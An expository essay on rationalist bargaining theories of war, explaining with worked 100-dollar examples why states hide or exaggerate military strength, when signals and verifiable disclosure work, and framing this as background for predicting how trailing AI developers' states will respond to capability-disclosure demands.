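# Hidden Military Strength and Bargaining: Why States Misrepresent Their Power, and What This Predicts About AI Disclosure

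## Why hidden strength can cause a war that both sides would rather avoid

Bargaining theories treat war as a failed negotiation. Two states want the same territory, or influence over the same third country, and each can either settle for a share or fight for the whole. The theories try to explain why some pairs of states settle and others fight. Most mathematical work on the causes of war takes this view, which Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) traces back at least to Thomas Schelling's 1960 remark that most conflicts are essentially bargaining situations.

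James Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, gave this literature its central puzzle of why wars recur even though they are costly. Scholars had offered three answers. Leaders may be irrational and overlook the costs. They may enjoy the gains of a war while soldiers and citizens bear the costs. Or leaders who consider all the costs may still end up fighting. Fearon thought the first two answers were important in practice, but he studied only the third and treated each state as a single rational actor. He argued that nobody can tell how much irrationality adds to the danger of war without first knowing what rational states would do.

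Even when a war profits the side that starts it, both sides would have done better to agree beforehand on the division it produced. Suppose a state spends 10 billion dollars to conquer a province worth 50 billion, for a net gain of 40 billion. If the loser had handed over the province at the start, the winner would have gained the full 50 billion and the loser would still have its army. The lack of a world government explains why states are free to fight, but not why they would choose the option that gives both of them less.

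### War as a costly gamble

Fearon formalized this point with a small model. Two states, A and B, divide something worth 1, such as territory. A's share is x and B's share is 1 − x. If they fight, A wins everything with probability p, and B wins everything with probability 1 − p. Fighting costs A cA and costs B cB, both greater than zero.

A state's war payoff is what it expects to get from fighting, which is its chance of winning times the prize, minus its cost. This is p − cA for A and 1 − p − cB for B. A prefers a settlement to war when x > p − cA, and B prefers one when 1 − x > 1 − p − cB, or equivalently when x < p + cB. Both sides therefore prefer any division between p − cA and p + cB to war. This interval is called the bargaining range. Its width is cA + cB, and since both costs are positive, it is never empty.

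In Fearon's example, two players can divide 100 dollars if they agree on a split. If they don't agree, each can pay 20 dollars to fight for the whole sum, with an even chance of winning. Fighting is worth 50 − 20 = 30 dollars to each player on average, so neither should accept less than 30. Any split from 31–69 to 69–31 leaves both better off than fighting would.

The model measures the costs of war relative to the stakes, so two states with little to gain from beating each other have large values of cA and cB even if neither expects much damage.

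The result rests on three assumptions, which Fearon thought mild. The first is that there is some true probability of victory, whatever the two sides believe about it. The second is that leaders do not prefer to gamble, so they like a certain half of the prize at least as well as a coin toss for all or nothing. The third is that the states can divide the prize finely, which they could not do with a throne, for instance. Fearon allowed that an indivisible prize could in principle cause a rational war, but he doubted that it often does, because states can pay each other off or trade one issue against another. Powell pointed out that the two sides could avoid the losses of war even over a throne by drawing lots with the same odds that a war would give them, though the loser may refuse to honour the draw.

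### Disagreement about strength

The best-known answer to the puzzle predates Fearon's article. In *The Causes of War* (1973), the historian Geoffrey Blainey argued that "wars usually begin when two nations disagree on their relative strength". The weaker nation compromises when both know which one it is, but otherwise each holds out for more. A Hoover Institution review lists what Blainey thought governments weigh when they judge their chances: military strength in the likely theatre of war, the conduct of outside nations, unity or discord on each side, memories of the last war's suffering, the economy's ability to sustain a new one, nationalism and ideology, and the character of the leaders. A government can usually judge most of these things better in itself than in its rival. Blainey also thought that peace usually follows war because fighting settles the disagreement. He considered war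 "the most reliable and most objective test" of who is stronger.

In the 100-dollar bargain, if each player is certain of winning, each values the fight at 80 dollars after costs, and no split gives both that much. If each puts its own chance at 60 percent, each wants at least 40 dollars, and many splits still work. At 70 percent each, only the even split works, and above that none does. In general, if A puts its own chance of winning at p and B puts its own at r, no split satisfies both once p + r exceeds 1 by more than the two sides' combined costs, measured as shares of the prize.

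Fearon considered three ways that two rational states could come to hold such estimates. Leaders may believe their own patriotic rhetoric, which is more or less what Blainey meant by moods without a basis in fact. Or war may be so complicated that analysts with the same facts reach different forecasts. Neither of these is a disagreement between fully rational parties. Fearon relied on the game theorist John Harsanyi, who argued that rational people with the same information about an uncertain event should assign it the same probability. If A and B share all their information and A's chance of winning is 60 percent, B must put its own at 40, so they cannot both expect to win. That leaves private information, which is what one side knows about its own strength or will to fight that the other cannot observe, such as the quality of its troops, its war plans, or a promise from an ally.

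Even with private information, two rational sides cannot stay optimistic as easily as Blainey's thesis implies, because a rival's willingness to fight is a clue to its strength. *Mutual Optimism and War* (Fey and Ramsay 2007) illustrates this with a dice game. Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own number. They then say simultaneously whether they want to bet on having the higher roll, and the bet goes ahead, at a small cost to each, only if both agree. A 4 looks like a good roll, since it beats three numbers and loses to two. But Bob, reasoning the same way, will bet only on a 4 or better, so Alice's 4 can at best tie, and she should hold out for a 5. Bob can work this out too, so a 5 can also at best tie. That leaves only a 6 worth betting on, but two players who bet only on a 6 would always tie and pay the cost for nothing, so neither ever bets. Similarly, when two states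 are both willing to fight, each should conclude that it has overrated itself or underrated the other.

In the dice game, either player can prevent the bet by refusing it. Slantchev and Tarar, in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*, object that states rarely have this option. A state cannot impose peace on a rival that prefers war to the terms on offer. To avoid war, it has to offer better terms, and it may not know how much it must concede.

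Their model can be restated in the 100-dollar terms. A leading state (the stronger party in a bargain) makes a single offer to a trailing state (the weaker one), which can accept it or fight. Fighting costs each side 20 dollars. The trailing state is one of two types, or possible levels of strength, and only it knows which. One type still lags and would win a war 30 percent of the time, while the other has caught up and would win half the time. A lagging rival will accept 10 dollars, its expected payoff from war, but a rival that has caught up will fight if offered less than 30 dollars. If the leading state thinks there is a one in four chance that its rival has caught up, its choices look like this.

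| Offer to the rival | If the rival still lags | If the rival has caught up | Leading state's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 dollars | Peace; leading state keeps 70 | Peace; leading state keeps 70 | 70 |
| 10 dollars | Peace; leading state keeps 90 | War; leading state expects 30 | 75 |

The low offer is better on average, so a rational leading state makes it and accepts one chance in four of a war. That war would destroy 40 dollars, and both sides would have done better with any split that gave the rival between 30 and 70. A larger offer makes peace more likely but leaves the leading state a smaller share, which Powell calls the risk-return trade-off. With these numbers, the low offer is better as long as the leading state thinks the chance that its rival has caught up is less than one in three.

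Fey and Ramsay (2011), in *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight*, replied that when either side can start a war alone, mutual optimism is neither always necessary nor sufficient for war. The disagreement is largely about what should count as optimism. Both sides of the debate accept that private information can lead rational states to war.

### Capability and resolve

The hidden fact in that example is capability, meaning how likely a state is to win. A state can also hide its resolve, meaning how much loss it will accept to get its way. In the model, capability is p and high resolve is a low value of cA or cB. Uncertainty about either one can be enough to cause war. Two states may agree on who would win and still fight, if one makes a demand in the mistaken belief that the other will not think the issue worth a war. Fearon took this to refute the claim that wars require a disagreement about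 relative strength. Historians often explain wars this way. In their account of the Korean War, North Korea misjudged American willingness to defend the South, and the United States then misjudged China's willingness to defend the North.

A state also usually loses little by convincing a rival of its resolve, but if it reveals its capabilities by showing how it would fight, the rival can prepare.

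### Why states do not simply tell each other

Private information only partly explains such a war. In the example above, the leading state made its risky offer because it did not know that its rival had caught up. Had it known, it would have offered enough to avoid the war. Since both sides lose by fighting, both have a reason to share what they know. Fearon therefore concluded, "The cause of war cannot be simply lack of information". A full explanation must also show why states fail to share it.

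He argues that each state wants both to avoid a war and to get a good share of whatever is in dispute. Wanting a good share gives it reasons to mislead in opposite ways.

A state can gain by exaggerating its strength. A lagging rival that convinces the other side it has caught up receives 30 dollars instead of 10. Because a weak state can claim to be strong as easily as a strong one can, such claims (cheap talk) prove nothing and don't change the other side's demands. In July 1914, Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning was true, but it made little impression in Berlin, where the secretary of state, Gottlieb von Jagow, had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg".

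A state may also have an incentive to hide its capability or resolve, because revealing it would leave the state militarily exposed or spoil a first strike. It may hide its willingness to fight so as not to look like the aggressor. In the same crisis, the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, disguised how firmly Germany stood behind Austria to avoid looking like the aggressor, and so did not ask Britain directly what it would do in a war. Fearon thinks this may be why Britain's foreign secretary did not see the need for a stronger warning until 29 July, when retreat had already become difficult.

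Concealing strength is the more puzzling of the two practices, because a state that looks weak can expect worse offers. The 100-dollar bargain shows roughly why a state might do it anyway. Suppose the trailing state has caught up through a weapon that the leading state could counter if it knew about it. While the weapon stays secret, the trailing state wins half the time, and war is worth 30 dollars to it. If it reveals the weapon, its chances fall back to 30 percent and it can expect an offer of 10 dollars. It therefore does better to stay silent and fight. Both sides would prefer a peaceful split that gave the trailing state 40 dollars, but the trailing state can justify asking for that much only by revealing the weapon, which would let the leading state counter it.

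Fearon described this trade-off but did not model it. His example was Japan in 1904, whose leaders could not convince Russia of their army's strength without risking the plan that depended on it. He thought it plausible that concealment explains some disagreements about relative power, but conceded that the theoretical logic "has not been worked out". His formal results cover a state that makes claims about its resolve and is tempted to overstate it.

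If other states don't believe what a state says about its strength or resolve, it can try to convince them by mobilizing troops or signing an alliance treaty. Such acts can be informative if a weaker or less resolved state would not find them worth copying, but they can also raise the risk of war. Fearon suggested that, in the extreme, a rising state may seek out a war to demonstrate strength that others doubt.

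### What private information leaves unexplained

Fearon was unsure how many wars hidden capability has caused. If it mattered often, diplomatic records should sometimes show leaders concluding that a stubborn opponent must be stronger than they had thought. He knew of no clear case, though leaders often revise their views of a rival's resolve. He suspected that the difficulty of forecasting wars might account for more disagreements about power than secrets do. This was his impression of the archives, not a count of cases.

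He also described a second route to war, the commitment problem, which can occur without hidden information. A deal fails because one side cannot bind itself to keep it later. In the standard case, a rising power would promise not to exploit its future strength, but nothing will hold it to that promise once it is strong. Its rival may then prefer to fight now, even if both agree on who would win today and who would win in ten years.

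Powell thinks this second route explains much that private information cannot. Of 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years, and by then the fighters usually know each other's capabilities and resolve quite well. He adds that Britain became more willing to fight Hitler as it grew more certain of what he wanted. The two problems can occur together in actual crises, and Fearon left it to later research to work out how fear of a rising rival affects bargaining between states that also keep secrets.

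Game theorists have since modelled bluffing, verifiable proof of strength, feigned weakness and inspection. Experimenters have had volunteers bargain in the laboratory with strengths that only one side knew, and political scientists have tested statistically whether wars break out more often where strength is hard to judge. Historians have reconstructed what particular governments hid or inflated, including the Soviet Union when its nuclear arsenal was far smaller than the American one. The record on AI is short, so predictions about how a trailing state will respond when others ask it to disclose its capability must rely mainly on the models and these older cases. What trailing developers and their governments have disclosed so far provides a first check.

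## Formal models of bluffing: why exposed weakness brings larger demands

Adding a third possible strength for the trailing state to the 100-dollar bargain makes it easier to see what a weak state gains when others cannot tell it from a stronger one. As before, war costs each side 20 dollars, and the leading state makes one offer, which the trailing state either accepts or answers with war. The trailing state now wins a war 50, 35 or 20 percent of the time, depending on its strength. Its war payoff is therefore 30, 15 or 0 dollars, and it accepts any offer at least that large.

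A leading state that knew its rival's type would demand 70 dollars from the strongest type, 85 from the middle type and all 100 from the weakest, leaving them 30, 15 and 0 dollars. There would be no war. Even the weakest type would give in, because after paying for a war it could expect nothing from fighting either.

### One offer to a rival of unknown strength

Now suppose the leader knows only that the three types are equally likely. If it offers 30 dollars, every type accepts and it keeps 70. If it offers 15, the strongest type fights, which leaves the leader 30 dollars on average, while the other two accept and leave it 85, so its overall average is about 67. If it offers 0, only the weakest type accepts, and the leader's average drops to about 58. The leader therefore offers 30 to avoid a war with the strongest type, and the weakest type receives 30 dollars that it could not have won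 by force, a gain economists call an information rent.

The leader's best offer changes as it becomes more confident that its rival is weak.

| Chance that the rival is strongest, middle, weakest | Leader's average if it offers 30 | If it offers 15 | If it offers 0 | Chance of war under the best offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One third each | **70** | 67 | 58 | 0 |
| 25, 25 and 50 percent | 70 | **71** | 69 | 25 percent |
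| 20, 20 and 60 percent | 70 | 74 | **75** | 40 percent |

In the bottom row, the leader does best to offer nothing. It has a 60% chance of facing the weakest type and taking the whole prize, and otherwise it has to fight.

The table also shows how much a trailing state would lose if the leader discovered its true strength. In the top row, exposure would cost the weakest type 30 dollars, the middle type 15, and the strongest type nothing. In the bottom row, exposure would cost no type anything, because each already gets only its war payoff. The leader would still gain from knowing the state's strength, averaging 91 dollars instead of 75. The 16-dollar difference is the average loss from war, which destroys 40 dollars and happens four times in ten. Secrecy therefore protects a weak state only while its rival thinks it might well be strong. If the strongest and middle types are equally likely,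 the leader makes the full offer of 30 dollars as long as it puts the chance of the weakest type below about 45 percent.

The leader's best offer also depends on its own cost of war. In the top row, it avoids any risk of war because a war would cost it 20 dollars. If a war cost it less than 10, it would do better to offer 15 and accept a one-in-three chance of fighting the strongest type. Fearon proved a general version of this for a rival whose costs of war are unknown. If the state making the demand has low enough costs of its own, its best demand always carries some risk of war.

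Seeming weaker can only lower the offer in this model, so a model of feigned weakness must give the leader another way to use what it learns, such as arming against its rival.

### Announcements that cost nothing

Fearon added a step at the start of the model in which the trailing state can make any claim about what it would fight for. This does not help, because every type would make whichever claim brought the largest offer.

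Fearon's proof covers a rival whose war costs are unknown, in every equilibrium where the leader does not choose its demand at random. (In an equilibrium, no player can do better by changing only its own strategy.) In these equilibria, the leader makes the same demand whatever the rival says, and the overall risk of war is the same as if no one could communicate. Fearon suspected that this also holds when the leader randomizes, but he could not prove it. The same reasoning works when the rival's strength is unknown, because a rival of any strength that would accept an offer prefers a larger one.

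An announcement can still change the leader's beliefs, as long as it does not change its actions. If the three types are initially equally likely, a message that lowered the leader's estimate of the strongest type's probability from 33 to 30 percent would leave 30 dollars as its best offer, so the trailing state would have no reason to prefer one message to another.

This hurts states that tell the truth. In the bottom row of the table, even if the strongest type truthfully announces that it would win half the time, the leader will still offer it nothing. To be believed, the strongest type needs evidence that the leader can check, or an act that a weaker state would not copy.

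Talk works better when the two sides have more interests in common. In 2004, the economists Sandeep Baliga and Tomas Sjöström modelled an arms race in which most states would rather not arm if they were sure the other side would not. They found that costless messages can bring the chance of an arms race close to zero if states that would always arm are rare enough. A trailing state that claims to be strong has less in common with the state it is trying to convince, because every extra dollar it obtains comes from that state.

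Gyarmathy and Lukyanov (2025), in *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps*, studied messages of reassurance between two groups that meet repeatedly. A normal group prefers peace if it trusts the other side, and a bad group always chooses conflict. In their basic model, messages that place no burden on the sender convey nothing, because a bad group can send them as easily as a normal one. If the burden differs even slightly between the two kinds of group, the messages become partly informative again. This suggests that Fearon's result depends heavily on talk placing no burden at all on the sender. But the paper models messages about peaceful intentions, not claims about military strength.

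### Signals that a weaker state would not copy

Fearon listed five common ways for a state to back its words with a sacrifice or a risk: mobilizing troops, signing alliance treaties, building weapons, supporting troops in a foreign country, and making public commitments that would hurt its leaders politically at home if they broke them.

A cost that is the same for every type may not be enough to make such an act convincing. If the example has no middle type and the leader adds 10 dollars to each offer as a safety margin, it offers 40 dollars to a rival it believes is the strongest type and 10 to one it believes is the weakest. A strong state that the leader mistakes for a weak one will refuse the 10 dollars and fight, which is worth 30 to it, so it would pay up to 10 dollars for a signal that brought it the offer of 40. The weakest type would pay up to 30 for the same signal, because otherwise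 it would get only 10. The weakest type would therefore pay any flat fee that the strong state would pay, so paying the fee doesn't show the leader which type it faces.

A risk of war works better as a signal of strength, because war is worse for a weak state. Suppose that mobilizing starts a war 75 percent of the time and otherwise brings the offer of 40 dollars. The strongest type expects 32.50 dollars from mobilizing, compared with 30 from fighting. The weakest type expects 10 dollars, the same as it would get by staying quiet. At any risk above 75 percent, only the strongest type mobilizes, so the leader can treat mobilizing as a reliable sign of strength.

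As Fearon noted, such a signal can make war more likely. Suppose the leader thinks there is a 60 percent chance that its rival is the strongest type. If no signal were possible, it would offer every rival 40 dollars and there would be no war. If it expects strong rivals to mobilize, it treats a rival that doesn't mobilize as weak and offers it 10 dollars. A strong rival then does best to mobilize, and war breaks out about 45 percent of the time. If the leader would otherwise have offered every rival 10 dollars, mobilization makes war less likely, because a strong rival would have refused and fought every time. The risk needed to convince the leader shrinks as the gap between the two offers narrows.

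Gyarmathy and Lukyanov reached a similarly mixed result for reassurance. In their model, a normal group will sometimes make a sacrifice to send a private message of peace after it thinks it has seen the other side choose conflict. Bad groups copy the message if it requires too little sacrifice, and nobody sends it if it requires too much. Between those extremes, fewer conflicts start, but the ones that do start last just as long. If messages sometimes leak, a leaked success can bring permanent peace, while a leaked failure makes later generations more distrustful, can lengthen conflicts, and can make hostility permanent.

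### What a state reveals by yielding

A trailing state also reveals its weakness when it accepts a low offer, since only a weak state would accept it. In a single bargain this doesn't matter, because the dispute is over by then. Todd Sechser, a political scientist, considered what happens if the leading state can make another demand.

In Sechser's *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion*, only the target knows its own resolve, but both sides know the odds of victory. Suppose the odds are even and the prize is again 100 dollars. War would cost a resolved target 20 dollars, so its war payoff is 30. War would cost a less resolved target 50 dollars, so its war payoff is 0, and in a single dispute it would accept an offer of nothing. Now suppose a second dispute may follow, and both sides value that prospect half as much as the present dispute. If the less resolved target yields, the leader learns that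 its resolve is low and offers it nothing next time. If it fights, the leader takes it for a resolved target and offers 30 dollars, which is worth 15 today. The less resolved target will therefore refuse any first offer below 15 dollars.

A leader that understands this can offer 15 dollars and get its way with the less resolved target. Whether it should make such a risky demand depends on how likely it thinks it is to face a resolved one. In a single dispute with these numbers, if a war would cost the leader 20 dollars, it takes the risk as long as it puts that chance below 43 percent. If a war would cost it only 10 dollars, it takes the risk up to 50 percent. Sechser drew two conclusions that he thought ran against conventional wisdom. Stronger states do not necessarily get their way without a fight more often, because their strength leads them to demand more. Threats succeed more often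 against targets with a reputation for resolve, because leaders demand less of them.

In the autumn of 1939, Stalin wanted territory from Finland to protect Leningrad against a German attack. His demands included a naval base at Hanko, a new border on the Karelian isthmus and several islands in the Gulf of Finland. To find out how much the Finns would concede, Soviet negotiators pointed at a map and asked about one island after another. The Finns recognized the tactic and refused to answer. When the talks failed, the Soviet Union invaded, and after more than three months of fighting Finland gave up more land than Stalin had first asked for. By one estimate, the war killed 127,000 Soviet soldiers.

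Sechser (2010) used this crisis in *Goliath's Curse* to explain why threats by strong states so often fail against much weaker ones. A target that yields damages its reputation and invites further demands. The challenger could still get the target to yield by demanding less or paying compensation, but Sechser argued that strong challengers tend to underestimate how much yielding would harm the target, and so offer too little. Finland is an imperfect test of his theory because the islands themselves, as Fearon noted, had military value. The Finns feared that Stalin would use them to press for more, and they could have feared this even if yielding would have revealed nothing about their resolve.

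Sechser's later statistical work gives his theory some support. In *Reputations and Signaling in Coercive Bargaining* (2018), he examined more than 200 coercive threats and found that targets gave in more readily when they had less reason to expect another challenge. A strong state could try to reassure its target by promising to stop after one concession, but its strength makes the promise harder to believe. The survey experiment in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* asked a nationally representative sample of Americans about a hypothetical dispute with China. Its results support the claim that power makes threats more credible and assurances of restraint less so.

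### Results that hold for any bargaining procedure

A single take-it-or-leave-it offer greatly simplifies diplomacy, and small changes to the rules can change a model's predictions. Bahar Leventoğlu and Ahmer Tarar modelled a longer exchange of offers in which either side can start a war at any point. They found equilibria that always end in peace, even though one side's cost of war is secret. In *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining* (2011), Fey and Ramsay asked which results must hold whatever the rules are.

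To answer this, they used the revelation principle, a theorem Roger Myerson published in 1979. Each side reports its strength to an imaginary referee, who applies a fixed rule that assigns a settlement or a war to every pair of reports. By the theorem, any equilibrium of any bargaining procedure has the same outcome as some rule of this kind under which both sides do best to report honestly. If no such rule can guarantee peace, no sequence of offers, threats and summits can either. Fey and Ramsay added the condition that each side can always refuse a settlement and fight.

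They proved that when a state's strength is secret and its war costs are known, a stronger type never does worse than a weaker one. Under the same conditions, the weakest types never fight, the strongest always do, and those in between sometimes do, though any of these groups may be empty. The three-type example fits this pattern. With equal odds, all three types receive 30 dollars. In the bottom row of the table, the strongest, middle and weakest types receive 30, 15 and 0 dollars, and only the weakest avoids war.

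Fey and Ramsay also proved that a procedure can guarantee peace only if every type expects the same settlement. If a strong type could expect better terms than a weak one without risking war, the weak type would imitate it. Hidden strength therefore brings better terms only where war is possible.

Whether any procedure can guarantee peace then depends on the cost of war. In the bottom row, the leader would win 71 percent of the time on average, so war is worth 51 dollars to it. The strongest rival would accept no less than 30 dollars. An arbitrator could award the rival 40 dollars and the leader 60, whatever either side claimed, and neither would choose to fight. The leader would rather make its own final offer, which earns it 75 dollars on average. The 40 percent chance of war therefore depends on the leader's control of the bargaining as well as its ignorance of the rival's strength.

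If war cost each side only 10 dollars, no arbitrator could secure peace just by dividing the 100-dollar prize, because war would be worth 61 dollars to the leader and 40 to the strongest rival. Fey and Ramsay showed that a third party can still secure peace in such cases by paying the difference, which here is one dollar. When war is cheap and uncertainty about strength is wide, the payment needed can approach the value of the whole prize.

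Peaceful settlement is easier when states hide their resolve than when they hide their strength. If both sides know each one's chance of winning, an arbitrator can give each a share equal to that chance, and neither would suffer the losses of a war to get the same amount. This doesn't work when strength is hidden, because neither side knows what its share should be. Fey and Ramsay's example is the Middle East before the 1973 war. Few people doubted that Israel would defend itself, but Egypt and Syria were unsure how well its army would cope with a surprise attack on two fronts.

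### When states have options short of war

All of these results assume that a crisis ends in either a settlement or a full war. States can also impose sanctions, launch cyberattacks, arm a rival's enemies or carry out limited strikes. Kenkel and Schram (2023), in *Uncertainty in Crisis Bargaining with Multiple Policy Options*, call such measures hassling. They studied a state with secret abilities that has to respond when a rival does something harmful, such as building a new weapon. When the same secret affects both how well the state would do in a war and how well it can hassle, the usual pattern does not always hold.

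They give two small examples, restated here on a scale of 100.

| | Payoff from war | Payoff from hassling | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First example, weaker type | 10 | 5 | War |
| First example, stronger type | 20 | 30 | Hassling |
| Second example, weaker type | 20 | 50 | Hassling |
| Second example, stronger type | 40 | 30 | War |

In the first example, only the weaker type goes to war. The stronger type would do better in a war than the weaker one, but its advantage in hassling is even larger. A secret cyber capability could have this effect, since it helps in a war and also makes a limited attack possible. Kenkel and Schram compare this to Israel's response to the nuclear reactor it discovered in Syria in 2006. Israel had a secret electronic method of disabling Syrian air defences, and used it to destroy the reactor in a single raid without a wider war.

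In the second example, the stronger type does worse than the weaker type, getting 40 rather than 50. This can happen when the same factor that makes war more attractive makes lesser measures less useful. For instance, leaders who hope a war would rally the public behind them may gain little from imposing a tariff.

Kenkel and Schram then used the referee method to show when these reversals can occur under any bargaining procedure. If hidden strength also makes hassling more effective, a stronger type never does worse than a weaker one, but it may fight less often if its advantage in hassling is larger than its advantage in war. If hidden strength makes hassling less effective, stronger types fight more often, as in the older models, but a type that settles can do worse than a weaker type that also settles. Fey and Ramsay's pattern returns when nobody uses hassling in equilibrium. Kenkel and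 Schram treat whether a particular secret helps or hurts a state's options short of war as an empirical question, and they expect the answer to vary across crises.

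## Formal models of proof: when a state that can show its strength will do so

In September 1862, during the American Civil War, Confederate troops tried to take the railway bridge at Munfordville, Kentucky, from about 1,200 Union soldiers under John Wilder. They demanded his surrender, attacked when he refused, and lost badly. Two days later Braxton Bragg arrived with about 24,000 men, and the Confederates again told Wilder that he faced overwhelming force. A weak attacker would have told him the same, so he asked to see it. The Confederate general Simon Buckner rode with him along the lines. Wilder counted the gun positions and surrendered without another battle.

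The political scientist David Lindsey, in *Military Strategy, Private Information, and War* (2015), uses this episode to illustrate an option that most bargaining models leave out. In those models, a state can make claims without proof or take risks that a weaker state would avoid. Buckner instead used provable disclosure, which means showing the other side evidence of strength that it can check and that cannot be faked. Bismarck did much the same in 1887, when he showed the Russian ambassador his secret treaty with Austria during difficult negotiations.

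If strength is this easy to prove, it is puzzling that strong states ever have to fight to prove it. The explanation depends largely on what the opponent can do with the information. Wilder was already surrounded, so counting the guns probably gave him little he could use.

### How silence comes to reveal weakness

Economists first worked out the logic of easy proof for sellers. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, described a seller with a closed box that could hold up to 100 apples. The seller cannot lie, but he can say less than he knows. If he says there are at least six apples, buyers conclude there are exactly six, because with seven he would have said at least seven and charged more. If he says nothing, they conclude the box is empty. Buyers assume the worst his statement allows, so he does best to tell them everything.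 Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a similar result for a salesman who can withhold facts about his product but cannot misreport them.

The same reasoning works for a trailing state that wants a larger share of the 100 dollars, with one change to the earlier bargain. When the leader made a final offer, the strongest type never got more than its war payoff, so it would gain nothing by proving its strength. Suppose instead that the two sides evenly split the 40 dollars that a war would destroy. The three types have war payoffs of 30, 15 and 0 dollars, so they would get 50, 35 and 20 dollars in a settlement.

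If a leader thinks the three types are equally likely and cannot tell them apart, it would pay a silent rival the average, 35 dollars. The strongest type can get 50 by proving its strength, so it does. Only the middle and weakest types then remain silent, and the leader would pay a silent rival 27.50. The middle type can get 35 by proving its strength, so it does too. The leader now knows that any silent rival is the weakest type and pays it 20. Economists call this process unravelling, and it exposes the weakest type even though that type has disclosed nothing.

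Before the trailing state knows its own type, its expected payoff is 35 dollars with or without unravelling. Unravelling moves 15 dollars from the weakest type to the strongest.

Milgrom pointed out that his result assumes an extreme form of checking, in which the buyer can tell whether the seller has held anything back. Suppose instead that half of all trailing states, whatever their strength, have no evidence to show, and the leader cannot tell them apart from states that choose to keep quiet. The strongest and middle types still disclose when they can. But some silent rivals are now strong, so the leader pays each silent rival 31.25 dollars, and the weakest type gets 11.25 dollars more than it would if everyone had evidence.

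Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only a few facts. The salesman then reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes the rest are no better than the least favourable one he reported. Grossman's proof covers only claims that an outsider can check easily, such as the weight of a diamond. A doctor's claim to be the best ulcer specialist in the world is too vague to check. Wilder could count guns, but he could not have checked the quality of Bragg's officers in the same way.

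### When proof teaches the opponent how to respond

Unlike a diamond's weight, evidence of military strength may help an opponent prepare. Suppose proving its strength lowers a state's chance of winning by a fixed number of percentage points, because the leader learns how to counter it. The settlement then falls by the same number of dollars. The outcomes below assume that the leader first pays silent states the average, then revises that amount as types prove their strength.

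| Points lost by disclosing | Strongest type gets by disclosing | Middle type gets by disclosing | Who discloses | Silent states get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 35 | Strongest and middle | 20 |
| 5 | 45 | 30 | Strongest and middle | 20 |
| 10 | 40 | 25 | Strongest only | 27.50 |
| 15 | 35 | 20 | None | 35 |

Unravelling stops at the middle type once the loss from disclosure exceeds 7.5 points, because that type then gets more by staying silent alongside the weakest type than by proving its strength. At a loss of 15 points, the strongest type gets 35 dollars whether or not it proves its strength. At any larger loss it does better by staying silent, so all three types can stay silent together.

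These outcomes also depend on how the leader interprets silence. Suppose the loss is 10 points. If the leader assumes every silent rival is the weakest type and pays it 20 dollars, the middle type will disclose, because it gets 25 dollars even after the loss. Only the weakest type then stays silent, so the leader's assumption is correct. If the leader instead expects the middle type to stay silent too and pays silent rivals 27.50 dollars, the middle type does stay silent, so this assumption is also correct. The suspicious leader pays about 28 dollars on average and the more trusting one about 32, which gives leaders a reason to build a reputation for suspicion. The strongest type faces the same situation at losses between 15 and 20 points.

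Better intelligence can hurt the leader here. Suppose its spies discover a silent rival's strength three times in four, but not how to counter it. If disclosing means a loss of 10 points, the strongest type can expect at least 42.50 dollars from silence and only 40 from disclosing, so it stops disclosing. All the types then stay silent, and the leader pays 35 on average. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) gives a general version of this result, showing that when verifiable disclosure is costly, better outside information can leave the person receiving it worse off.

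Nobody has fought in these examples, because silence always brought an acceptable settlement. But a leader that thinks its rival is probably weak may offer it very little if it stays silent. The rival can then disclose its strength, which helps the leader counter it, or fight with its secret intact. Fighting costs the rival 20 dollars, which is also its half of what peace would save, so war is the better choice when disclosure would lower its chance of winning by more than 20 points.

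### Lindsey's model: fighting to keep a plan secret

In Lindsey's model of this choice, both states know the balance of forces and the costs of war, but only the trailing state knows how good an alternative it has to its obvious plan of attack. The leading state makes one offer. The trailing state can accept it, start a war, or reveal its secret at no cost and with complete credibility. If it reveals the secret, the two sides split the saved war costs evenly.

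If war comes, the trailing state attacks by the obvious (direct) route or the alternative (indirect) one, and the leader, without seeing this choice, prepares against one of them. The trailing state's chance of winning is then:

| | Leader prepares against direct attack | Leader prepares against indirect attack |
|---|---|---|
| Trailing state attacks directly | ap | p |
| Trailing state attacks indirectly | bp | abp |

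Here p is the general balance of forces. The surprise parameter, a, is the fraction, between 0 and 1, of its chance of success that an attacker keeps when the defender has prepared against the right attack. When a is small, surprise matters a great deal. The parameter b measures how good the indirect plan is compared with the direct one. It equals 1/a for the strongest type, 1 for the middle type and a for the weakest. Each side also bears a cost, c.

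Lindsey illustrates the types with the Second World War. In 1943 the Allies behaved as the weakest type: they had no option in the Mediterranean as good as invading Sicily, but pretended to have an army ready to attack Greece. In 1944 they were the middle type, because secret floating harbours made a landing in Normandy possible, but it was better than one at Calais only if the Germans defended Calais more heavily. In 1945 the United States was the strongest type against Japan, because its leaders thought the atomic bomb was better than an invasion whether or not the Japanese knew about it.

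With p at 40 percent and a at one half, the chances of winning come out like this.

| Trailing state's attack | Leader prepares against direct attack | Leader prepares against indirect attack |
|---|---|---|
| Direct, any type | 20 | 40 |
| Indirect, strongest type | 80 | 40 |
| Indirect, middle type | 40 | 20 |
| Indirect, weakest type | 20 | 10 |

If the leader knows it faces the strongest type, it prepares against the indirect attack and limits that type to a 40 percent chance of winning. If it knows it faces the weakest type, it prepares against the direct attack and limits that type to 20 percent. The middle type wins 30 percent of the time because the leader cannot predict which attack it will use, even when the leader knows its type. If the types reveal themselves, the strongest therefore settles for 40 dollars, the middle for 30 and the weakest for 20.

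Now suppose war costs each side 8 dollars. The strongest type prefers a secret war to revealing itself unless the leader prepares against the indirect attack at least 80 percent of the time. The weakest type does too, unless the leader prepares against the direct attack at least 60 percent of the time. No posture can deter both, so a poor opening offer creates some risk of war even though every type could prove its strength for free.

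Suppose the leader thinks there is a 5 percent chance that its rival is the strongest type, a 35 percent chance that it is the middle type and a 60 percent chance that it is the weakest. The leader's best choice is to make an offer that no type wants. The strongest type then fights, the middle type reveals itself, and the weakest type fights one time in six. The leader prepares against a direct attack 60 percent of the time. War breaks out 15 percent of the time, and the weakest type starts two-thirds of these wars.

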